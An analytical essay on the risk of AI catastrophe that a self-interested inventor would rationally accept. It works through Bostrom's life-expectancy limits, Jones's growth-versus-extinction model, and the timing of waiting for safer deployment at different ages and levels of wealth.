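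If the machine offered only more income, a fairly low risk of death might be enough to make a selfish person oppose ever building it, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value for her. Longer life could be worth much more to her. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. If a successful launch gave them 60, launching would raise their life expectancy at any risk of immediate death below a third, because two thirds of 60 is 40. If success stopped ageing and gave them about 1,400 years, the limit would be 97%. Someone who only wants to maximize her life expectancy can therefore believe most of the grim estimates of the risk and still reject a permanent ban.

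Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would accept anything like these odds. He is 58, and he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 she would take for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, and he objects partly because he cares about future generations, which a narrowly selfish person does not. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But that bet offers no more years on average than refusing it, so anyone even slightly cautious would turn it down. Their refusal is little evidence that they would also refuse a bet that could multiply their remaining years by 35.

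A selfish inventor is more likely to heed a warning against building the machine *this year* than one against ever building it, because she can wait and still hope to enjoy it later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. If she launches now, she has an 80% chance of surviving. If she waits a year, the risk falls to 18%, but she has to live through the year. If she is young, with a 0.1% chance of dying that year, her overall chance of surviving is 0.999 × 0.82 = 81.9%, so waiting is in her interest. If she is very old, with a 10% chance of dying that year, it is only 0.9 × 0.82 = 73.8%, so launching now is in her interest.

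In general, if *m* is her yearly chance of dying and *d* is the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk, she does best to wait until the risk falls to *m* / (*m* + *d*). The same formula reproduces the results of *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* if *m* is instead the yearly danger to humanity or to a government. The table gives the risk above which she should wait.

| Her yearly chance of dying | If the risk falls 10% a year | If the risk falls 2% a year |
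|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a healthy young adult) | 1% | 5% |
| 1% (roughly age 60) | 9% | 33% |
| 10% (roughly age 85) | 50% | 83% |

The warning succeeds with the young adult at almost any risk that worried researchers mention, including the survey's 5–10% and Grace's 19%. At 19%, it succeeds with the 60-year-old if safety research is quick but fails if the research is slow, because waiting then gains her too little. It fails with the 85-year-old either way. A selfish founder in her thirties who says she is rushing to save her own life is therefore probably making a mistake, unless she thinks the risk is very low or that research will hardly reduce it. If she is rushing for profit or fame, which she might lose by waiting, the table does not apply to her.

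The formula counts only the chance of living to enjoy the technology, not the value of the years spent waiting. On Hear This Idea, Grace argued that if something might kill you, it is good to have more time, even if you have no process for making it safer. This is clearly right when death is nearly certain, because a year's delay is then another year of life. When the risk is low and the technology could provide centuries of health, an old person may lose more by waiting than they gain.

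Grace also questions whether people have to choose between superintelligence and dying at the usual age. She thinks existing kinds of AI could do a lot for medicine and longevity, particularly if researchers focused on them. Bostrom is less hopeful about the timing, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. But he agrees that effective anti-ageing therapies could justify waiting much longer. If a treatment cut a 60-year-old's yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.1%, the risk at which she should stop waiting would fall from 9% to 1% with quick safety research, and from 33% to 5% with slow research.

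## How much risk a self-interested inventor would accept for higher income

This section assumes that the machine offers only higher income, because a longer life could be worth so much that it is easier to consider later. A selfish inventor who switches the machine on then risks her life for the chance to be richer for the rest of it. How much risk she would accept depends on how much better a richer life would be for her.

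### The break-even formula

Let the rest of her life as it is be worth 1 to her, and let death be worth 0. If the machine works, the rest of her life is worth 1 + *g*, so *g* is her gain as a share of what her life is worth already. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, switching the machine on has an expected value of

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (1 + *g*).

Leaving it off is worth 1. Switching it on is therefore better whenever

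*p* < *g* / (1 + *g*),

and the right-hand side is her break-even risk.

Suppose success would make an average person's life 10% better. The average person's break-even risk is then 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1%. An inventor who would also collect the profits and the fame might gain 50%, so her break-even risk is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. An inventor who cares little about fame and can already buy nearly everything she wants might gain only 5%, so her break-even risk is 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%.

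A selfish inventor can be too reckless or too cautious for everyone else. If the actual risk is 20%, the ambitious inventor switches the machine on although the average person wants it off, while at 7% the rich inventor leaves it off although the average person wants it on.

An inventor's break-even risk depends only on the ratio of her own gain to her own loss. The restless inventor in the earlier example had a break-even risk of 60% partly because she had little to lose. The number of other people who would die does not appear in the formula.

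Estimating *g* is the hard part. Ten times as much income surely doesn't make a life ten times better, but it isn't obvious whether the improvement is 5% or 50%.

### What extra income is worth

Economists often describe the benefit of income with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption. In the most common version, a single number called gamma (γ), the coefficient of relative risk aversion, determines how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If gamma is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich she is. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so her welfare approaches a ceiling. If gamma is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

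The economist Charles Jones, who worked with Hall on health spending, used this function in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. He is not the Jones who co-wrote Jones and Summers. A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

Jones needed an estimate of how people weigh money against life. He took a typical American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If average US consumption counts as 1, and *c* is a person's consumption on that scale, her welfare in a year is

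- 6 + ln *c* if gamma is 1,
- 7 − 1/*c* if gamma is 2,
- 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) if gamma is 3.

All three give the average American a welfare of 6 today. If gamma is 2 and her consumption doubles, her welfare rises to 6.5, so *g* is 0.5 / 6 and her break-even risk is 0.5 / 6.5, or 7.7%. The next table shows the same calculation for larger gains, assuming she would otherwise stay as rich as she is now.

| Permanent rise in consumption | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
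|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

Someone with log utility would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited wealth. If their coefficient of relative risk aversion (gamma) is 2 or 3 instead, unlimited wealth is worth only slightly more to them than ten times their present wealth.

### Jones's model

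In Jones's simplest model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% or 2% risk of extinction. Jones chose 10%, far above the average US growth of about 2% a year over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He describes the risk figures as "completely made up". To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant forever.

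Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for a person who consumes *c*. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the growth rate, at the price of a small chance of losing everything. It is worth doing as long as

yearly risk × *v*(*c*) < growth rate,

so society should stop when *v*(*c*) reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones writes this as *v*(*c*) = *g*/δ, where δ is the yearly risk and *g* is now the growth rate, not the gain in the break-even formula.

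For the average American, *v*(*c*) is 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, the risk in the first year of AI is as bad for her as losing 6% of her consumption, but she gains 10%, so she should start. At 2%, the risk is as bad as losing 12%, so she should not start. Gamma doesn't affect whether she should start, because Jones chose each version of the function so that *v*(*c*) is 6 today.

Gamma determines when people should stop taking the risk. As they get richer, another 10% of consumption adds less to their welfare, so a year of life becomes worth more in comparison. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With log utility, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only when people are about 55 times as rich. If gamma is 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when they are only 57% richer.

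| Gamma | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's business school, Jones said he was surprised that people with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone when the yearly risk was 1%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the same people would refuse to run the AI for even a day.

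A self-interested inventor would choose a 33% risk, but their break-even risk is higher. Becoming 55 times as rich raises their welfare from 6 to 10, so if offered that increase as a single gamble, they would accept a risk of up to 4 / 10, or 40%.

Population size does not affect any of these results. If twice as many people are alive, extinction kills twice as many, but growth also makes twice as many richer, so population size cancels out. Jones calculates how many years a benevolent planner would choose to run the AI on behalf of the whole society. A selfish person with the same gains and risk would choose exactly the same number.

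A selfish inventor's interests coincide with humanity's if everyone has the same wealth and tastes, and growth and danger affect everyone equally. The inventor would then make the same choices as a benevolent planner, even with eight billion lives at stake.

### When people are not identical

The result fails if the inventor gets more of the growth than other people do. Suppose each year of AI raises her consumption by 30% and everyone else's by 10%, and everyone starts at the US average. She would start the AI at any yearly risk below 30 / 6 = 5%, but the others would accept only a risk below 10 / 6 = 1.7%. At a yearly risk of 3%, for example, she would start it even though everyone else would want to stop her.

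Differences in wealth can have the opposite effect. Jones points out that people in poor countries, and poor people in the United States, should be more willing than the rich to gamble on faster growth, by an amount that depends on gamma. The table gives the highest yearly risk at which a person would start the AI if it raised everyone's consumption by 10% a year.

| Yearly consumption | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 |
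|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $400,000 | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| $4 million | 0.94% | 0.014% |

If gamma is 2, a year of life is worth 69 years' consumption to someone who consumes ten times the US average. She would turn the machine on only if the yearly risk were below about 0.14%, so at a risk of 1% she would keep it off, while the average person would want it on. With log utility, a year of life is worth only 8.3 years' consumption to her, and she would turn it on at a 1% risk, as the average person would.

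A gamma of 2 seems to exaggerate the caution of very rich people. It implies that a woman who consumes $4 million a year would give up about $260,000 a year for the rest of her life to avoid a single 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, which is roughly an American's chance of being killed on the road in a year. Some rich people spend a lot on safety, but plenty of them ski, fly small aircraft and ride in ordinary cars. With log utility, she would give up about $4,200 a year, which seems more believable. If log utility is closer to the truth, wealth makes inventors a little more cautious than other people rather than a hundred times more cautious.

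### Whether founders tolerate more risk

Jones suggested in the Stanford article that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be unusually tolerant of risk and so "may be more willing to take these gambles". Many people would find this plausible, because founding a company usually means giving up a safe salary for a venture that will probably fail.

Experimental evidence that entrepreneurs are more willing to take risks is weaker than the stereotype suggests. *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees, using a sample of 2,288 people. The entrepreneurs considered themselves less risk averse than the others considered themselves. But according to the paper's published version, the entrepreneurs were no less risk averse in choices with real rewards, and differed only in being less loss averse.

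Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Many people refuse a coin flip that would win them $110 or cost them $100, although its expected value is positive and the sums are far too small to affect their standard of living. An entrepreneur who minds losses less is more likely to accept. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect founders to be somewhat bolder than the model predicts when a gamble has a serious downside. It gives no reason to assign them an unusually low gamma, because gamma does not measure loss aversion.

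No one knows how far this applies to the chance of killing everyone, because experimenters can offer people money but can't put their lives at stake. Ordinary entrepreneurs may also be a poor guide to the few people who lead the development of a dangerous technology. People who dislike the risk can leave for other work, so those who remain are probably bolder than the average entrepreneur.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI laboratories to make the decision for everybody, and they think these people's public appearances and careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". Humanity might then act much less cautiously than a typical person would. But they don't measure anyone's risk aversion, and conduct alone can't show how averse to risk someone is, because a founder who doesn't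 mind a 10% risk and a founder who thinks the risk is 0.1% may both go ahead.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much risk a benevolent planner would accept. In one case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone immediately, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45% if gamma is 1, about 0.28% if gamma is 1.5 (their text misprints this as 0.0028%), and about 0.001% if gamma is 2. If gamma is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk below 100%.

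The very low figures are hard to believe because of how Growiec and Prettner measure welfare. They assume that life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, whereas Jones fits his welfare function to an estimate of the value of life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Jones puts US living standards at only about 50 times those of the poorest countries. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same calculation would give an acceptable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

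By their calculation, the planner would also accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth if the extinction came late enough. With a gamma of 1, it must come at least 42 years after AI takes over, and with a gamma of 1.5, at least 196 years after. These dates depend on the same doubtful scale. But a selfish 50-year-old who expected to live another 30 years would have no reason to object to extinction at either date.

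### Growth without the machine

Jones's simplest model assumes that nobody gets richer while the AI is off. This makes the gamble look better than it is, because people who decline it would probably get richer anyway, only more slowly.

His second model corrects this. Society chooses once whether to adopt AI and face a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopt it and have consumption grow by 2% a year. If AI raises growth to 10%, the break-even risk is 35% with nearly log utility, 4.9% with a gamma of 2 and 1.9% with a gamma of 3. Even if AI made everybody infinitely rich at once, the break-even risk would be only 7.1% with a gamma of 2. Without ordinary growth it would be 14%, as in the first table. Ordinary growth halves it because it would bring people much of the way to the ceiling without any gamble. These figures assume that AI does nothing for health, and Jones's limits are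 far higher if it also lengthens life.

Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% to the simpler model and spreads the risk over the years when the AI runs. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. By the original rule, that cuts the total risk of extinction from about 31% to about 14%. The planner stops sooner because each year of AI now adds only eight percentage points to the growth people would have had anyway, and because extinction destroys a future in which they would have kept getting richer. In another of his cases, the planner no longer starts the AI at all. The change is modest when AI raises growth so much that the ordinary 2% matters little.

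A selfish inventor should make the same correction, but for her own income. If her company already sells a safe and profitable product, she can expect to get richer without the dangerous machine. If the company will fail unless she launches the machine, her alternative is worse than her present life, so her break-even risk is higher than the formula gives.

### Pausing to make the machine safer

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the risk. Houlden tries to work out when a delay does more good than harm. In his first test, AI would raise growth to 30% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, and a six-month pause would lower that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises total welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, and if the planner either discounts the future little or gets the risk down to 0.9%. At best, the pause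 makes the future 3.27% more valuable. In some other cases it makes the future about 0.4% less valuable, because everybody gets rich half a year later.

He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case the best pause lasts 5 years and cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%. In another it lasts 13 years and cuts the risk to 0.27%, after which the planner runs the AI for much longer than before. Houlden originally found that pausing was best only if risk fell fast and either the discount rate was low or the utility function flattened slowly.

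In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. His code had searched for a local optimum, a choice better than the ones close to it, and had missed better choices further away. This can easily happen with pauses, since a short pause may be worse than none even when a long one is better than none. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some additional cases. Houlden left the old table in place, so it is not good evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile.

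He also warns that a pause lowers the risk only if people use the time for safety work. This is a particular problem for a selfish inventor, because she would pay for her safety research while everyone benefited.

### Objections to the model

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which halting technological progress is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, new technology can reduce the total danger, either by providing protection sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. In later work, Jones also considers how much people should spend on reducing the risk.

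The break-even formula can account for this. Suppose that without the machine there is a 5% chance that some other catastrophe kills everyone, and that a working machine would prevent it. The rich inventor who gains 5% from success now compares (1 − *p*) × 1.05 with 0.95 instead of 1, and her break-even risk rises from 4.8% to 9.5%. Everybody else's rises too, since they face the same background danger, so the objection does little to show that inventors and the public disagree.

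Houlden credits Philip Trammell with a different objection, that new medicines, foods and devices may raise the ceiling on welfare. The richest person a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics. With a gamma of 2, a person who consumes ten times the US average has a welfare of 6.9 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 0.1 / 7, or 1.4%. If new products also raised the ceiling to 8, her break-even risk would be 1.1 / 8, or 14%. A rich inventor who expects her machine to create things that nobody can buy today may therefore accept far more risk than Jones's model implies.

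Growiec and Prettner, who use the same kind of function as Jones, admit that gamma has several roles in it. Gamma determines both how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of rich and poor years and what risk of extinction they accept. Nobody has shown that the people who like a steady income are also the most afraid of extinction. An inventor could save carefully for her old age and still be reckless about AI, or the other way round.

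Jones notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has a 10% chance of dying either way, but many people feel that extinction is much worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. Someone who cares about her descendants should therefore accept less risk of extinction than of an ordinary death. A narrowly selfish inventor takes no comfort in leaving children behind, so she treats the two risks alike. Her break-even risk for extinction can therefore be higher than that of a parent with the same income and gamma.

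## How the prospect of a longer life changes the calculation

A rich inventor has little reason to risk her life for more money, but she may have a strong reason to risk it to live longer. In money terms, a year of life is worth more to her than to a poor person, but this is true of both the years she could lose and the years she could gain, so the two effects cancel out. If a machine would turn 40 remaining years into 80 of the same quality, the break-even risk of death is 50% for both a billionaire and a farmer. The prospect of longer life therefore removes much of the disagreement between rich and poor, but it creates one between people who expect to die soon and people who have time to wait.

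### The same unit as the risk

Jones explains the difference by pointing out that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Suppose an AI carries a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction, and its medical discoveries cut a person's yearly chance of dying from anything else from 1% to 0.5%. Her overall yearly chance of dying falls from 1% to 0.8%. She is safer with the AI on, whatever her gamma is, even if it never raises her income.

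Jones adds longer life to his second model, in which society decides once whether to adopt AI. Without AI, people face a 1% chance of dying each year and live for 100 years on average. With AI, the chance falls to 0.5% and the average lifespan rises to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Gamma | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption, half the mortality |
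|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

Most of the increase for the cautious people in the lower rows comes from longer life alone. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, plus another 1% a year for the chance of dying. A person's whole future is then worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 of today's years. Halving mortality raises this to 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years, so the break-even risk is 1 − 50/67, or 25%, before counting any growth in income. The calculation is the same for a selfish person who discounts her own future at 1% a year. If she did not discount it at all, the break-even risk for doubling her life expectancy would be 50%.

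With a much lower discount rate, Jones's limits rise above 90% even when gamma is 3. But much of the value behind those higher limits goes to future generations, who would also live longer, and their benefit gives a narrowly selfish person no reason to accept such a risk.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom considers a much larger gain than a doubling of life expectancy. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. If that chance never changed, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 divided by 0.0007). He assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy at birth and its median age.

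These assumptions produce the earlier limit of 97%, while a gain of only 20 years gives 33%. Bostrom's general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life. Launching is better than never launching if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *p* is the risk that everyone dies at launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the value of a year of life before and after it. If each year became twice as good, the 97% limit would rise to 98.6%, and the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

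The figure of 1,400 years is less important than it looks. A life of 200 years would already justify a risk of up to 80%. It matters more whether the treatment reaches everyone, as Bostrom assumes. Suppose an ordinary person thinks she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting it and will otherwise live for her usual 40 years. Success would give her an average of

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years,

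so her break-even risk is only 1 − 40/53.6, or 25%. An inventor who is sure of her own treatment still has a limit of 97%, and the two would disagree about any risk in between.

### Impatience and enough years

A life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as a life of 40 years only to someone who values distant years as much as near ones. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future at 3% a year, which is a quite ordinary degree of impatience. To them even an endless life is worth only 33 of today's years. The 1,400-year life is worth 32.6 years and the 40-year life is worth 18.2, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

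People may also value later years less because they already have so many. Bostrom represents this with another gamma, unrelated to income, which describes how fast extra years of life lose their value. He sets it at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. If life expectancy is treated as a fixed number of years, the longer life is worth 35^0.74 (about 14) times as much as the shorter one, and the break-even risk without discounting is 93%.

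This gamma represents very mild caution. A person with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 years, but would accept one between immediate death and 103 years. She would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 1,400 years only if her gamma were above 0.8. If Haggstrom is right in guessing that most people would reject even a 1% risk, then either extra centuries are worth almost nothing to them or they have reasons unrelated to their own lifespan. Haggstrom believes the second. He considers the reply that people are confused about what they really want, but calls it a kind of paternalism that he would not favour at such odds.

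Some people think a life is complete at about seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects that it comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to live, but we can infer little from it about how much they would risk to live a thousand years.

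Inventors may want longer life more than other people do. Alex P, who has spent time among longevity enthusiasts, reports in *Alex P's Shortform* that many are excited about AI curing ageing and dismiss concerns about safety. This is one person's impression of enthusiasts, not inventors. If inventors resemble them, they would accept more risk than the public would, even for a benefit that everybody shared equally.

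### Waiting for a safer machine

The limits so far assume a choice between launching now and never launching. An inventor can usually launch later, when the machine is safer. Bostrom cites a timing model that Damon Binder published in 2021, the same model in which humanity waits until the deployment risk falls to about 1% and a frightened government waits only until it falls to about 9%.

Let *b* be the yearly background risk, *k* the rate at which research reduces the deployment risk each year, and *p* the deployment risk today. Waiting a year costs a fraction *b* of the chance of reaching deployment alive. It also cuts the deployment risk by *k* × *p*, which raises the chance of success, 1 − *p*, by a fraction *kp* / (1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain is larger than *b*, and the two are equal when

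*p* = *b* / (*b* + *k*).

The earlier limits for people of different ages come from the same formula, although Binder did not apply it to individual lifespans himself.

Bostrom's average person has 40 years left, which can be modeled as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If research cuts the deployment risk by 10% a year, she should launch when that risk has fallen to 2.5 / (2.5 + 10), or 20%. A person with 15 years left faces a 6.7% yearly chance of dying and should launch at 40%. If the deployment risk is now 30%, the person with 15 years left wants to launch today, while the person with 40 wants to wait about four years.

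Bostrom's own timing model also counts the years people live before the launch, but this hardly changes the answer. For the person with 40 years left, the launch risk is 19% instead of 20%. The table shows how long she should wait according to the formula in his appendix.

| Risk if she launches today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
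| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When the risk is 50%, she waits longest if research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, the research is soon finished, and if it is very slow, she gains too little by waiting.

Discounting usually lengthens the wait before launch. Someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 2% a year should launch now if she doesn't discount, but should wait about 22 years at a discount rate of 3%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the same discount rate means she should launch when the risk reaches 15% instead of 19%.

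Impatience has the opposite effect if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, because waiting postpones the better life. With the same 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress, she launches once her risk of dying falls to 25% if life would then be twice as good. She never launches at a risk above 34%, however good that life would be, because beyond a certain point all that matters to her is her chance of reaching it. Even an inventor who expects a wonderful future should therefore wait rather than launch a machine that is 50% likely to kill her, if research is making it safer at that pace.

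### Pausing at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the machine exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it would be like, and use it to help with their work. After a year or so they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to build the machine quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

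He also models a developer who does not know how dangerous her machine is. At first she considers seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% equally likely, which average 50%. The machine then takes periodic tests, each of which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test before any further safety work would lower her estimate to about 20%, and failing it would raise her estimate to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than to fix the date in advance.

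A purely selfish developer would benefit from this kind of testing, because the machine could kill her too. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans based on the results.

### Why the waits should probably be longer

Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die soon, so the constant yearly risk of 2.5% in Bostrom's model describes them poorly. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of 8 billion people, which is less than a third of the rate in his model. If 0.8% of people die during a year's wait and the wait cuts the deployment risk by a tenth, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7%, not 19%. Death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction matters less for a wait of several decades.

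The rise in the chance of death with age matters a great deal for a middle-aged inventor. A 40-year-old American has about a 0.2% chance of dying within a year. If the machine's risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, she should wait about 13 years and launch at 53, when the risk is about 5%. A model that assumes a constant yearly chance of death would have her launch within the first year. A 70-year-old has roughly a 2% chance of dying within a year, so the highest machine risk she should accept is about 17%. The constant model puts that limit at 40% for someone with 15 years left.

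### Old inventors and young ones

These differences can lead people who have built the same machine to disagree about when to launch it, even if they judge the odds correctly and hope for the same thing. If the machine's risk is 10% and falling by a tenth each year, a selfish 70-year-old investor should want to launch it now, while a selfish 40-year-old engineer should want to wait for most of a decade.

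Age also divides the public. Old people account for most deaths, so adding up everyone's chances of surviving gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 7%, although a typical younger adult would want to wait until the risk was lower. "Humanity's interest" in longer life is therefore a compromise between age groups, even if nobody considers future generations. A selfish inventor should be willing to wait longer than this compromise implies at age 40, but less long at 70.

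Bostrom thinks that poor and miserable people, like the old and the ill, should prefer earlier dates than people who are comfortable. Poor people have less to lose if the machine fails and more to gain if it brings abundance. In his constant-risk model, with a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress, a person whose life would become only a tenth better should launch at a risk of 17%, while one whose life would become four times better should launch at 30%. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom concludes that this only narrows the gap in remaining years.

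He also concludes from this that people who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, as many policy analysts do, should favour an earlier launch than people who count everyone equally.

On these grounds, a healthy, wealthy founder in her forties should be more cautious than most people. If she is in a hurry anyway, her motive may be one that Bostrom mentions in a footnote: "glory, profit, influence".

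Bostrom also sees a danger in leaving the decision to people who have time to wait. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades and then hand the decision to another group that prefers the same. The launch might never happen, and all of them would eventually die of old age.

### Parents and children

Although love of family is not narrowly selfish, it is so common that a realistic calculation of an inventor's interests should include it. Bostrom argues that its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Haggstrom objects that this covers only people already alive, whereas he also cares about later generations.

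Even among people alive today, the effects of caring about others need not cancel out for any particular person. Suppose the 40-year-old inventor cares about her 85-year-old mother's survival as much as her own. Her mother has about a 10% chance of dying within a year, so their average is 5.1%. If research cuts the machine's risk by a tenth each year, the inventor's limit rises from 2% to 5.1 / 15.1, or 34%. If she cares instead about a young child, who has almost no chance of dying within a year, the average falls to 0.1% and her limit falls to 1%.

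Love for a parent can therefore make a middle-aged inventor far more reckless. Love for a child makes her only slightly more careful, because she already had a selfish reason to wait. A grandchild has a larger effect on an 85-year-old inventor, whose limit falls from 50% to about 33% if she cares about the child as much as herself.

### When safety research brings the launch forward

The earlier warning that publishing a safety technique can backfire also comes from Binder's model. Cutting the deployment risk from 12% to 6% brings it below the frightened government's limit of 9%, but leaves it above humanity's limit of 1%.

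Whether publication does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If research would have continued to reduce everyone's risk by a tenth a year, the government would have deployed in about three years anyway, when the risk reached 9%. In that case, publication leads the government to deploy sooner and at a lower risk, which is better for humanity too.

The warning is right in a different case. Suppose a careful group could keep its techniques secret, cut its own risk to 1% and deploy first, while the government's risk stayed at 12%. If the group published its early work, the government could deploy at 6% risk before the group had finished. Secrecy would then be better for humanity, provided the group was as careful as it believed and would have finished first. Safety researchers rarely know either, so the argument is generally a weak reason to keep a useful technique secret.

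The problem is worse when the selfish actor is old. An 85-year-old who accepts a risk of up to 50% might hold back at 60%, but she would launch if a technique cut the risk to 45%. A selfish 40-year-old would still hold back at that level.

### What the 97% figure means

Many readers took the 97% limit as a recommendation. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say that the model makes such a risk acceptable. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that limit, and it leaves out much that matters. He also denies in the paper that the analysis alone supports any particular policy. But the misunderstanding is partly his fault, since he headed the table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk if post-AGI life expectancy is 1,400 years".

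Footnote 21 caused a separate dispute because it allows readers to interpret the risk as the expected share of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Critics argued that almost everyone would find that plan horrifying, and that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on.

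Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that although a random lottery gives everyone an equal chance, it produces very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself.

Both answers appeal to morality, which a narrowly selfish person ignores. If the survivors are chosen at random, she has a 3% chance of a very long life under either plan, so she is indifferent between them. The footnote therefore doesn't change what a selfish inventor would accept, but it does show why adding up everybody's selfish interests is a doubtful way to decide what humanity should accept. Two plans can look identical to people who consider only their own survival, even though most people would strongly prefer one of them when thinking about everyone.

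The selfish inventor also stops being indifferent if she can influence who survives. If she could reserve a place among the 3%, she would find the second plan very attractive.

### Longer life without the machine

Grace suggests that existing kinds of AI could do much of the medical work. That would weaken the assumption behind all these figures, that people must launch superintelligence to escape ageing. If people can get longer lives from something safer, they have much less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

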